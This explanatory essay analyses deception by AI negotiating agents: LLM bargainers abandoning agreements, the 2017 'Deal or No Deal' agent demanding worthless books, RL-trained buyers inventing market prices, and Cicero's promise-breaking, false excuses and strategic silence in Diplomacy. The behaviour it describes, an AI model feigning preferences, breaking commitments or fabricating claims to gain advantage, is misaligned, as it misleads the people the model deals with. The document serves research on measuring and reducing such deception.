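Theory suggests that pre-existing meaning can make a large difference. Blume and colleagues describe a 2006 model by Chen in which a small share of senders always tell the truth and a small share of receivers always believe them. Under one further assumption, the game then has a single equilibrium, which approaches the most informative one in Crawford and Sobel's model as the honest and trusting players become rarer. This rules out babbling. Honest and trusting players can exist only if the messages already mean something. Trust also has a drawback, because receivers can believe messages too readily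 even when they know what the sender stands to gain. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* calls this pattern credulity.

A shared language also let the models work with partners they had not trained with, which networks with separately learned codes generally cannot do. At a ratio of 0.5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 mini together achieved 79.8% of the best joint score, more than either achieved with a copy of itself (63.7% and 68.2%).

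The agents understood each other but did not always keep their agreements. Yao and colleagues used a language model to label the transcripts, and by its labels an agent abandoned a public commitment in 17.1% of all rounds and in 41.7% of the rounds where the agents exceeded the stock. In some cases, an agent proposed a division and then worked out its purchase from scratch in its private notes, without mentioning the proposal. In others, after its partner had accepted the plan, the agent switched to a purchase that would earn it more.

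Hidden information explained only part of the agents' shortfall in joint score. In a further test with Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the researchers showed both agents all the projects before they talked. The average joint score rose from 79.6% to 85.3%, but the agents abandoned commitments almost as often as before (13.8% of rounds, compared with 14.8%) and became more likely to repeat a poor division from the previous round.

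It is unclear how many of the agreements were broken deliberately. Yao and colleagues attribute the breaches mainly to the models losing track of what they had agreed, but acknowledge that they have not fully separated such failures from rational defection. The instructions may also have encouraged some strategic behaviour, because their formatting example included the private thought "I should bluff."

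## How a trained bargainer comes to feign a preference

A bargainer can mislead its partner without breaking any agreement, by giving a false impression of what it wants. Suppose two agents have to divide four hats and four balls. Agent A values each hat at 2.5 points and the balls at nothing. Agent B values every item at 1.25 points, so the whole pool is worth 10 points to either of them. Each reports its values to a mediator, who chooses the division that makes the lower of the two reported scores as high as possible. The table shows three divisions in which B gets all the balls:

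| Hats for A | A's true score | B's score | A's apparent score if it copies B's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 6.25 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If A is honest, the mediator gives it three hats, because every other division leaves one agent with less than 6.25 points. If A instead claims to have the same values as B, all eight items appear equally valuable, and the mediator looks for an even split. A can then take all four hats and leave B the balls. Both appear to get 5 points, but A actually gets 10. The lie gives A 2.5 more points than honesty would, and B 1.25 fewer.

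A also needs some luck or influence, because any four items would look equally fair, including four worthless balls. The lie helps A only under some rules. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule in economics, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. With honest reports, the products for two, three and four hats are 37.5, 46.9 and 50, so A would get all four hats by telling the truth.

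Bargainers can also gain from other lies under Nash's rule. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, considered two people dividing a single good. Neither can hide that they want more of it, but they can misreport how quickly extra amounts lose their value to them. Nash's rule gives more to the person who reports a slower loss of value. Whatever the other reports, each does best to report no loss at all, so they end up with half each. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, extended the problem to several goods and let the bargainers choose rules for breaking ties as well as the preferences they report.

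### Lies that make an offer look fair

People use similar tactics. Suppose an employer and a recruit both want the job to be in Paris, but the employer does not know that they agree. The recruit can pretend to prefer Rome, then agree to Paris in return for a higher salary. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, found that participants in a laboratory simulation misrepresented a shared interest in 28% of their negotiations, and got favourable outcomes by doing so. Some misstated what they wanted, while others kept quiet when the partner offered the outcome that both preferred. The tactic was more common among self-interested people, and less common when both sides had realised that their interests matched.

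An item that is worthless to one bargainer creates almost the same opportunity. That bargainer loses nothing by giving the item to a partner who values it, but the partner may not know that.

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, worked out which false preferences would benefit a liar most while the deal still looked fair. In what they call the "fixed-pie lie", the liar claims to have the same preferences as the partner, as A does with the hats. The lie is believable because negotiators often assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. The researchers cite a proof that this is the best lie when the liar knows the partner's ranking of the issues, each side can misreport only its own ranking, and all the issues come in equal amounts. They also computed the result for all 14,400 pairs of rankings of five issues. Lying never reduced the liar's score, and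 when the issues could be divided into any proportions, it always helped except when the two sides' interests really were opposed.

Lying is harder for a bargainer that doesn't yet know what its partner wants. If it claims to like apples best and then learns that its partner likes them least, it has to accept the apples or admit the lie. In simulations where the bargainers exchanged information before making an offer, honesty sometimes earned more than lying.

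Gratch and colleagues then showed 75 people a dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit and asked each to imagine being one of the negotiators. The final offer was always the same, but the partner's statements about its preferences varied:

| Partner's statements | Accepted the offer | Fairness of the offer, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed the same preferences as the participant | 88% | 3.73 |
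| Honest | 58% | 2.81 |
| None | 56% | 3.04 |

The honest partner did worse because people could see it was keeping most of the benefit. This was a single imagined exchange with no money at stake, but it shows how a false preference can make the same offer more acceptable.

Gratch and colleagues suggest a simple defence: propose the reverse deal. In the example with the hats, B could offer A the four balls and ask for the hats. This swap would not lower A's score under the values it reported, but under its true values the score would fall from 10 to 0.

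### The "Deal or No Deal" experiment

Lewis and colleagues found what looked like feigned preferences in the Facebook agents whose broken English later made headlines. Two players had to divide a pool of five to seven books, hats and balls. The whole pool was worth 10 points to each player, and neither could see how the other valued the items. An item could be worthless to one player, but every item was worth something to at least one of them and some were worth something to both, so they could not both score 10.

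When one player declared a deal, each player separately entered the terms they thought they had agreed on, and both scored 0 if their entries differed. After ten turns, they could also stop without a deal, in which case both scored 0.

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, produced the 5,808 human dialogues, which covered 2,236 different combinations of items and values. They earned 15 cents per dialogue, plus 5 cents for a maximum score. They reached a deal 80.1% of the time and scored 6.0 points on average.

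A neural network received the number of items of each kind and one player's values, and learned to predict the whole conversation, including the partner's words. The resulting agent could talk like the workers but had no goal of its own. In the slides for his talk *Deal of No Deal?*, Mike Lewis says it agreed too easily.

In the next stage, the agent practised against a frozen copy of this imitation model in 4,086 simulated conversations. The researchers used REINFORCE, which makes the agent's words more likely after an above-average score. The credit for word t in a conversation of T words was

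credit = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's final score, μ is its average score so far and γ is 0.95. If the agent scores 10 when its average is 6, the last word gets a credit of 4 and a word 20 places earlier gets 1.4. The credit does not depend on whether a message was true or on how many points the partner got.

The researchers also gave agents a way to plan during the conversation, using rollouts, which are simulated continuations. Before each message, the agent followed these steps:

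1. Generate ten candidate messages.
2. For each candidate, simulate the rest of the conversation five times, with the network writing both sides.
3. Calculate the agent's score in each simulation, reduced according to how uncertain the final deal was, because a misunderstanding would earn 0.
4. Average the five results and send the candidate with the highest average.

For example, accepting an offer might earn 5 points in every simulation. Rejecting it and asking for more might earn 10, 10, 7, 7 and 0, an average of 6.8. The agent would ask for more, even if a person in its position would usually accept.

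Rollouts can favour messages that people rarely send. Lewis and colleagues note that a deceptive message would probably be unlikely under the imitation model, because the human users "were generally honest", but that it could still earn a high reward. If the network writes a certain kind of message 5% of the time, there is a 40% chance that ten candidates will include at least one. Planning can therefore make a rare human tactic common, provided the network sometimes proposes it.

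### Better deals, but fewer of them

The researchers tested four versions of the agent against the imitation model and against people, who believed that their partners were human. Each pair of scores gives the agent's average first:

| Agent | Score against imitation model | Deals with imitation model | Score against people | Score against people, agreed deals only | Deals with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
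| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 87.9% | 4.7 to 5.8 | 6.2 to 7.6 | 76.5% |
| Reward training | 7.1 to 4.2 | 89.9% | 4.3 to 5.0 | 6.4 to 7.5 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 92.9% | 5.2 to 5.4 | 7.1 to 7.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward training and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 94.4% | 4.6 to 4.2 | 8.0 to 7.1 | 57.2% |

The agent with both reward training and rollouts was the only one to outscore its human partners. It averaged 8.0 points to their 7.1 when they reached a deal, but only 57.2% of negotiations ended in one. Its average across all negotiations was 4.6, no better than the imitation agent's 4.7. It still outscored its partners overall because they averaged only 4.2 against it, compared with 5.8 against the imitation agent.

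The agent had learned to bargain against an imitation model that nearly always gave in. It often repeated the same demand every turn, which worked much better on the model than on people, many of whom preferred to walk away with nothing.

### The demand for worthless books

Lewis and colleagues write that they found "numerous cases" of agents showing interest in a worthless item and later conceding it. Their printed example comes from a conversation between a person and the agent with both reward training and rollouts. The pool had four books, two hats and one ball:

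| Value of each item | Book | Hat | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the agent | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| To the person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The agent first offered the person the ball and asked for everything else, including four books that were worth nothing to the agent. This would have left the person with 2 points, and the person refused. The agent then asked for just the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 10 and the person scored 6.

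The first demand could have helped by making an offer worth 6 points look generous compared with one worth 2. If the person assumed that the agent's values matched their own, they would also have thought they were getting the better deal, by 6 points to 4.

But the agent did not need to mislead anyone to justify this division. The table shows what happens for each number of hats the agent could receive if the person gets everything else:

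| Agent's hats | Agent's score | Person's score | Product | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 8 | 40 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 60 | 6 |

Giving the agent both hats is the Nash bargaining outcome under the true values and produces the highest total score. It also maximises the lower of the two scores, so the mediator in the opening example would have chosen it too. The demand for the books may have stopped the person from holding out for a hat, but the final deal isn't evidence that it did.

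The agent also never stated what anything was worth to it. Its opening message was a real offer that would have scored it 10 if the person had accepted, and its later statement that it needed the hats was accurate. The only claim about an item's value came from the person, who objected that the ball was "not going to give me anything", although it was worth 2 points. The person may only have meant that the ball was not enough. If the agent misled the person, it did so through what its demand implied.

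Lewis's slides give another example under the heading "Models apparently deliberately deceptive". Only one kind of item was worth anything to the agent, at 10 points. The conversation mentions three hats, so the hats cannot have been the valuable item, yet both sides asked for them.

### Strategy, imitation or greed

Lewis and colleagues concluded that their agents had "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". The survey *AI Deception* (2023) goes further, describing a "deceptive plan" in which the system feigned interest in items so that it could later pretend to compromise. If that is right, the agent asked for the books because this made the person more willing to give up the hats. This is possible because the agent used rollouts to simulate how its partner would respond before choosing a message.

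An agent that simply asks for as much as it can get could produce the same conversation. In this game, two hats and four books earn the agent 10 points, the same as the hats alone. Asking for worthless items therefore doesn't lower its score unless the request leads the partner to refuse, and the imitation model rarely held out. Once a partner does refuse, the worthless items are the easiest to give up. The agent then appears to compromise, without relying on what the partner believes about the books. In the printed example, two of the three kinds of item were worthless to the agent, so any demand for more than one kind would have included something it did not want.

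It is also possible that the agent picked up the tactic from people. O'Connor and Carnevale's results show that people use something like it, and Lewis and colleagues' blog post about the work calls it a tactic "that people use regularly". But the post also says the bot discovered it, and the paper's remark that the users were generally honest supports that account. Neither the post nor the paper reports how often the workers feigned interest in a worthless item. The imitation model may also have asked for such items by mistake, if it had not fully learned how people's requests depend on their values.

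These explanations are compatible. People may have supplied the wording, and reward training and rollouts may have made it more frequent because hard bargaining earned more reward. The published evidence is not enough to separate them, because it gives only "numerous cases" instead of a rate, and no comparable figure for the human workers or the imitation agent.

Researchers could first count how often people, the imitation agent and the reward-trained agents ask for items worthless to them in the same games. If the imitation agent asked for them as often as the others, reward training would not be the cause. A higher rate among the reward-trained agents would count against pure imitation, but greedy agents would also show a higher rate without feigning a preference.

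Researchers could test whether the demand for the books helped by running many games with the same values and partners, but replacing the agent's opening message with a request for only the items it valued. If the agent's average score fell, the demand had helped. This resembles the test for positive listening, except that it measures the sender's score.

A useful demand could still have arisen by accident, so researchers would also need to know why the agent made it. They could retrain the agent with a small penalty for every worthless item it ended up with. An agent that asked for everything because extra items didn't reduce its reward would now have a reason to stop. If asking for the books helped it get the hats, it could still gain by asking, as long as it usually gave up the books before the deal.

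The rollouts offer more direct evidence, because the program calculated an expected score for ten candidate messages before sending each one. Over many games, researchers could compare candidates that asked for an item worthless to the agent with similar ones that did not. If the simulated partners conceded more after such requests, and the agent chose them for that reason, the case for a learned strategy would be much stronger.

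### Tactics that depend on the partner

*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) describes six agents trained on the same task, each with a selfish or a fair reward and one of three training partners: the imitation model, a selfish agent or a fair agent. The selfish agent trained with the imitation model is equivalent to the reward-trained agent from 2017. Each agent then had nearly 100 conversations with people. Counting requests for worthless items in conversations like these would help show whether the habit comes from the reward or from an accommodating partner.

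Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *IB-RL*, repeated the frozen-partner design with modern language models and found the same weakness. They trained Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, to maximise its own points against a frozen partner, then tested it with others:

| Frozen training partner | Deals with that partner | Deals with a copy of itself | Deals with GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 89.7% | 56.3% | 79.4% |
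| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86.4% | 46.2% | 88.4% |

Neither agent had trained with GLM-5.2, a much stronger model, but both usually reached a deal with it, so some of what they had learned carried over. They did much worse with partners as demanding as themselves. The 2017 agent's agreement rate fell similarly, from 94.4% with the imitation model to 57.2% with people.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to agents exploiting one partner's habits. When they trained two agents together, each with its own reward, those agents reached deals with unfamiliar models in 93% to 98% of games. A feigned preference that worked on the frozen model in 2017 might likewise have exploited that model's habits and had little effect on any other partner.

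### Imitation and reward in a 2026 negotiator

Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, offer the clearest evidence of how imitation and reward each contribute to a bargaining tactic. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on six tasks that included "Deal or No Deal". For a task based on buying second-hand goods on Craigslist, they compared the buyer before training, after it had imitated example negotiations, and after further training on reward. In the table, 0 is the buyer's private target price and 1 is the seller's listed price:

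| Stage | Openings below target | Average opening offer | Average second offer | Average fourth offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3% | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| After imitation | 71% | −1.21 | −0.30 | −0.06 |
| After reward training | 78% | −1.48 | −0.73 | 0.01 |

Most of the change in opening offers came from imitation. Reward training then made the openings somewhat lower and the concessions slower. Reward training alone had not improved the original model on this task, because the model so rarely opened low that the reward had little to reinforce.

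In one game, the listed price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model first offered $209 but paid $275. The trained model offered $150 and then $165, turned down $250, and bought the item for $190.

The model's arguments also changed. During imitation training, the share of the buyer's messages that mentioned its private target price fell from 52.7% to 1.0%, while the share that referred to market prices or comparable items rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The task provided no information about other prices, so the model made up some of these references. Hua and colleagues call this "learned bluffing" and treat it as a limitation. Reward training mainly made the messages firmer, with phrases such as "final offer" appearing in 13.3% of them.

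We would expect this if agents learn tactics by imitation and reward selects among them. It does not settle what happened in 2017, because the buyer who opens with a low price does want to pay $150, whereas the 2017 agent showed interest in books that were worthless to it. But it shows that a reward-trained agent's bluff can come mostly from the examples it imitated, and that comparing the stages of training can reveal this.

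### Language models that bluff without bargaining training

An untrained baseline matters even more for current language models, because some already bluff. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that some models, most noticeably OpenAI's o4-mini, invented alternative offers to strengthen their position. If such a model invented offers after reward training, the training would not necessarily be the cause.

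In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eight language models on "Deal or No Deal" and three other tasks, without training them to bargain. The researchers' preferred measure of deception, belief misalignment, tracks how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs from the truth. By this measure, "Deal or No Deal" produced the least deception of the four tasks. The researchers attribute this to most models being poor at the game and responding literally. Telling the models to maximise their points made them less misleading in this task.

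In the same study, however, a language model that judged messages one at a time classified about 40% of those in "Deal or No Deal" as deceptive, the highest share in any of the four tasks. The two results are compatible because a false or misleading message may fail to change what the listener believes. But a claim about how often bargainers deceive depends heavily on what the researchers count.

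To feign a preference well, an agent must also use what it knows about its partner. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) gave language models information about the other side's preferences in negotiations over several issues. The models represented those preferences accurately in their reasoning, but this did not reliably get them better deals. They often made concessions on what the partner valued without securing gains on what they valued themselves. Opening offers strongly influenced the final agreement, which suggests that an inflated demand can get an agent a better deal even when the agent does not plan to mislead.

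*Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found a similar pattern in bargaining over prices. A buyer and a seller each had a private limit and could exchange messages and offers for up to six rounds. In some games, one side knew both limits and the other knew only its own. For example, a seller that would have accepted $1.29 for a kilogram of rice described $1.95 as a "fair price" to a buyer that did not know the seller's limit.

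A language model rated honesty from 0, for outright lies, to 4, for being helpful even against one's own interests. The informed sides in five untrained models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, close to the rating for statements that are misleading but technically true. Yet the informed side usually got the worse deal. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both sides, informed sellers got 29% of the available gain and uninformed buyers got 70%. The uninformed side typically opened with more extreme offers and conceded less, which helped more in these games than inside knowledge and misleading talk did.

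Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to maximise its profit. In several versions of the training, it became a stronger but less honest bargainer. When they trained buyer and seller together, the agents became aggressive, the outcomes favoured the seller, and the total gain was lower than before training. Because the reward covered only profit, this is better evidence than the 2017 examples that training for results can make a bargainer less honest. However, the dishonesty was about price limits, and the sale of a single product has no worthless item that an agent could pretend to want.

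## Tying messages to planned moves: Cicero and the dispute over its honesty

The "Deal or No Deal" agents earned reward for the final deal, so training shaped both what they said and what they accepted. For Cicero, an agent that plays the board game Diplomacy, Meta instead used reward only for choosing moves and had a separate model put the chosen moves into words. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues reported in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Other researchers read its transcripts and found what they considered planned betrayal.

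In Diplomacy, seven players each command the armies and fleets of a European power and try to capture supply centres. The map has 34, and a player who holds 18 wins outright. Each turn, players talk privately in pairs, then submit their orders simultaneously. Units of equal strength block each other, so an attack usually needs support from another unit, often an ally's. Players therefore need one another's help, but their agreements aren't binding.

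### From a planned move to a message

Self-play alone can produce an unbeatable policy in a two-player zero-sum game, but in Diplomacy it can produce one that doesn't fit how people cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore also used records of 125,261 games people played online. About 40,000 of these included dialogue, and together they contained 12.9 million messages.

Cicero begins by predicting what the other players will do. A network trained to imitate people gives each possible set of orders a probability τ(a), based on the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm called piKL then assumes that each player wants a good result but stays fairly close to human play. It uses the same kind of penalty that keeps a language model close to its original English, so the probability of each set of orders is proportional to

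τ(a) exp(Q(a) / λ)

where Q(a) is the expected score, on a scale where winning outright is worth 1, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose England has promised to leave the Channel. The imitation network gives an 80% chance that it will and a 20% chance that it will attack instead, and attacking would raise England's expected score by 0.05. If λ is 0.1, the predicted chance of an attack rises to 29%. If λ is 0.01, it rises to 97%. Cicero does not classify messages as true or false. A promise makes the promised move look more likely, and any profit from breaking the promise makes it look less likely.

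The expected scores come from a network trained by self-play, with a similar penalty for departing from human play. That network does not see the dialogue. Cicero uses it to choose its own orders, picking those with the highest value of

Q(a) + 0.003 log τ(a)

The second term favours orders that fit what Cicero has already said, but only weakly. If the imitation network assigns keeping a promise 100 times the probability of breaking it, the term favours keeping it by 0.003 × ln 100, or about 0.014. Cicero will then break the promise for any gain above 1.4% of the maximum score. For comparison, an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%.

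The chosen orders become part of an "intent", which controls what Cicero writes. The intent also includes a move for the recipient. Cicero picks the move that is best for itself from those that the recipient might plausibly make and that a person might propose at that point. For later turns, the intent contains moves predicted by an imitation model, because the future board is too uncertain to be worth planning in detail. Cicero's messages about next season therefore don't rest on a plan as its messages about the current turn do.

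A language model writes the message from the intent, the board and the conversation. To train it, the researchers had to label each human message with the moves it described. They used a second model to infer those moves from the conversation, because players lie and change their minds, which would have made their actual moves poor labels. Before training this second model, they removed the 5% of turns that looked least truthful, judging by how likely a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn" would be on the next turn. If a person wrote "I'll stay out of Belgium" and then attacked it, the label should still be staying out. The language model could then learn to write such a message when the plan was to stay out, rather than learning that attackers write it too.

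Experts judged 93% of the resulting messages consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 76% for a language model that saw neither the plan nor the board. Cicero then passed its messages through several filters, including these:

| Filter | What it removes | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Contradictions, impossible moves and similar mistakes | Caught 83% of nonsense messages |
| Intent | Messages that make Cicero's intended orders seem less likely | Caught 65% of mismatches, and removed 24% of other messages |
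| Value | Messages likely to make the recipient respond in a way that hurts Cicero | Experts preferred the accepted messages 62% of the time |

The test of the intent filter included only 20 mismatched messages, and the filter missed about seven of them. The value filter scores messages by their likely effect on Cicero's results, not by their honesty. If Cicero plans to attack England, a message that reveals the attack scores badly because England would defend itself. Bakhtin and colleagues compare revealing the attack to announcing "rock" in rock-paper-scissors.

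Cicero recalculates its intent whenever it sends or receives a message, and plays the latest one when the turn ends.

### Forty games against people

Meta entered Cicero in an online league between August and October 2022 without telling the other players that one of them was a program. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Over 40 games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and came first in a tournament with 21 participants. One player mentioned after a game that an account might be a bot, but no message during the games showed that anyone suspected it.

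Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. A promotional video quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI* went further than the paper, calling the agent "fundamentally honest and fundamentally collaborative".

### The North Sea transcript

Peter Park and colleagues disputed these claims in *AI Deception*, which first appeared in 2023 and was published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. Their main example comes from a game in which Cicero played France and people played England and Germany.

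Cicero proposed to Germany that one of them invade the North Sea at England's expense, and Germany agreed to do it. Cicero then offered England an alliance and promised to "support the North Sea", which England accepted. A summary of *AI Deception* by two of its authors quotes what Cicero told Germany afterwards: "Move to the North Sea, England thinks I'm supporting him."

Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that Cicero cannot have changed its mind, because it had already arranged the invasion with Germany when it allied with England. In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, then quickly suggested to Germany that they attack England. In another game, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement and said it had expected Russia to betray it.

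They also cite a false statement that had nothing to do with moves. After a technical failure kept Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. They suggest this may have increased the player's trust. But Cicero's intents contained only moves, so a claim about its personal life could neither match nor contradict them. Bakhtin and colleagues knew that the language model invented such details, which were common in the human messages, and blocked about 100 words and phrases to reduce them. Cicero was therefore more likely imitating those messages than acting strategically, though the player was misled either way.

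Meta did not contest the claims about deception when the news agency AFP asked about them. According to AFP's *AI systems are already deceiving us and that's a problem, experts warn* (2024), the company replied that Cicero was "purely a research project", trained only to play Diplomacy, and said it had no plans to use the research in products.

### Lying and changing plans

Members of the team had already defended Cicero in 2022. Mike Lewis, who also led the 2017 negotiation project, wrote that Cicero was "designed to never intentionally backstab" because its messages matched its current plans, but that "sometimes it changes its mind". The team's account, MetaAI_Official, wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that December that Cicero did not always follow through on what it had discussed but did not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. On this view, an agent lies about its plans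 only if it contradicts them at the time, so an agent that sincerely promises help and later decides to attack has broken a promise but has not lied.

A single change of plan cannot explain the order of the North Sea messages, but Cicero could have planned to help Germany, switched to supporting England and then switched back. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* accepts that this is technically possible but calls it an absurd way to think about deception. It argues that Meta's rule was too "porous" because it let Cicero reverse its plans from one message to the next.

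The language model may also have written a promise that did not match the intent, and the filter may have missed it. Or the promise may have referred to a later turn, for which Cicero had only predicted moves. The published messages are not enough to tell which of these happened, because they do not show Cicero's intent when it wrote each one.

The word "premeditated" is hard to reconcile with Cicero's design, however. Cicero planned orders for its units, but Bakhtin and colleagues write that it did not model how its dialogue would affect relationships over the course of a game. It had no way to plan a false alliance over several messages and betray it later. The value filter came closest to such planning because it favoured messages that left the recipient poorly prepared for Cicero's orders, but it only removed the worst of the messages the language model had already generated.

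Cicero could betray an ally without planning to. Suppose it is deciding whether to attack England, whose fleet is guarding the coast:

| Situation | Expected score if it stays out | Expected score if it attacks |
|---|---|---|
| England is guarding the coast | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| England believes Cicero's promise and withdraws | 0.20 | 0.23 |

At first, Cicero plans to stay out and tells England so. England then withdraws its fleet, which makes attacking worth 0.03 more than keeping the promise. This is more than the 0.014 by which Cicero favours consistency in the earlier example, so it attacks. Every message matched Cicero's plan when it was sent, but England loses its coast because it believed Cicero would stay out.

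This defence is weaker for the last message to Germany. Whatever Cicero had intended earlier, it now indicated that England was relying on support that would not come, and it told this to Germany rather than to England, which needed to know.

### Silence and excuses

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, describes how it withheld information in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a collection of accounts of surprising AI behaviour. When Cicero had decided on a move that would anger another player, it often stopped writing to that player. Its candidate messages were honest about the plan, and the filter rejected them all because sending them would have hurt Cicero's position. The original paper describes a milder value filter that removed at most three of eight candidates, so other filters may have contributed to the silence.

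If Cicero still planned to work with the player afterwards, it quite often opened the next round of talks by apologising, writing that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes it learned this from people, who often say such things after a silence. Players often accepted the excuse and continued to cooperate, unless Cicero had used it on them before.

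The excuse was false, but it did not contradict Cicero's intent, which covered present and future moves but not the reasons for past ones. The silence protected the attack, and the apology then repaired the relationship, although no part of Cicero had planned the two together. This is better evidence of a recurring pattern than the remark about the girlfriend, though Zijlstra does not count how often it happened.

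### Counting broken promises

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) compared Cicero's behaviour with people's. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Unlike the league players, these people knew they were playing with a computer. They entered their planned moves before each round of talks and marked every message they sent or received as truthful or a lie. The researchers took Cicero's planned moves from its recorded intents.

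A program then extracted the moves that each message promised or proposed. It counted a commitment as broken when a player promised a move but did not order it. It counted persuasion as successful when a player ordered a move that someone had suggested and that was not in the player's original plan.

| Sender | Recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Successful attempts at persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
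| Person | Person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person | Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | Person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people were both more deceptive and more persuasive than Cicero. However, the difference in broken commitments nearly disappears when they are counted per game instead of per message. Cicero sent about 205 messages per game and each person about 107. By the researchers' totals, each copy of Cicero broke about 1.3 commitments per game and each person about 1.4.

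Both figures are rough. Only about half of the cases the program flagged were really broken commitments, and it missed 29% of the real ones. It could not detect the betrayal of a general alliance, and it also counted honest changes of plan. The study therefore suggests that Cicero was no worse than people at keeping specific promises, but does not show how many of its promises were insincere.

The people in these games trusted Cicero less than they trusted one another. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. These suspicions are a poor measure of actual lying, since recipients spotted only five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling one another. People also lied more often to Cicero, in about 5% of their messages to it, compared with 2% of their messages to one another.

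Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but its messages may have contributed little. In 180 further games between copies of Cicero, three copies could send messages and four could not. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres on average, while the most useful kind of message added only 0.2 more than random messages from old games. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which introduces a way to test general language models on the game, also attributes Cicero's success mainly to strategy. Messages may matter more against people, who were easier to persuade than Cicero was. Still, these results weaken the suggestion in *AI Deception* that repeated deception helped Cicero win its North Sea game by a wide margin.

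### What conditioning on a plan can guarantee

Conditioning messages on an intent can make an agent sincere about its planned moves when it writes, though how reliably it does so depends on the language model and the filters that check its messages. The agent may still withhold information its partner needs, or later act differently from what it said.

Designers could make Cicero more loyal by increasing the weight on consistency. With a weight of 0.03 instead of 0.003, breaking the promise in the earlier example would have to gain Cicero 0.14, about as much as an average player's whole score. But the same term would also discourage unusual moves when Cicero had promised nothing. Completeness would require Cicero to warn its partner whenever it abandoned a plan they had discussed, and the value filter exists partly to block such warnings.

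Another option is to change the rules so that agreements are binding. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022) did this by giving agents a protocol for agreeing on joint plans as contracts. An agent that signs a contract cannot change its mind about the moves the contract covers, so its partner does not have to rely on its sincerity.

None of these measures would stop an agent from misleading others through its moves. Meta also built Diplodocus, an agent for a version of Diplomacy without messages. Zijlstra recalls playing Austria in a game where Diplodocus, as Italy, moved into one of his home centres. It then built fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support his, which had no tactical purpose but looked like an offer to cooperate. When Zijlstra began to work with it and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus immediately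 launched a crippling attack.

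## What it takes to call a tactic deception

Diplodocus sent Zijlstra no messages, so it cannot have lied to him. Whether it deceived him depends on how deception is defined. If a deceiver must intend to create a false belief, someone would have to show that Diplodocus ordered its units to support his for that purpose. If it is enough that the orders misled him and helped Diplodocus attack, deception is much easier to show. Disagreements about the demand for worthless books in "Deal or No Deal" and about Cicero's promises also depend on which definition is used.

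### Intending to create a false belief

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. Lying requires a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but nobody has to believe it. Deception occurs only if someone comes to hold the false belief, and it can be done without a statement, as in Kant's example of someone who packs a bag as if leaving on holiday in order to catch a thief. True statements can also deceive. For example, Mary went out with her former boyfriend Valentino last night, but when John asks whether she has seen him this week, she truthfully replies that Valentino has been ill for two weeks, which leads John to believe, as she intended, that she has not seen him.

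The agent in "Deal or No Deal" never said what the books were worth to it, so its demand for them was not a lie. The demand could still have been deceptive if its purpose was to convince the person that the agent valued the books.

Philosophers disagree about whether a deceiver must believe the claim is false. Thomas Carson argues that he need not, as long as he does not believe it is true. On this view, a man who knows nothing about the condition of a bridge deceives you if he intentionally convinces you that it is safe and it is actually dangerous. The Craigslist buyer that made up market prices would fit this definition if it had the necessary intention, because the task gave it no information about those prices.

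Some philosophers also count preventing a true belief as deception, while others call this keeping someone in the dark. Cicero hid its plans from players it was about to attack by no longer writing to them. That silence would count as deception on the broader view, but on the narrower one only if it also kept those players believing something false.

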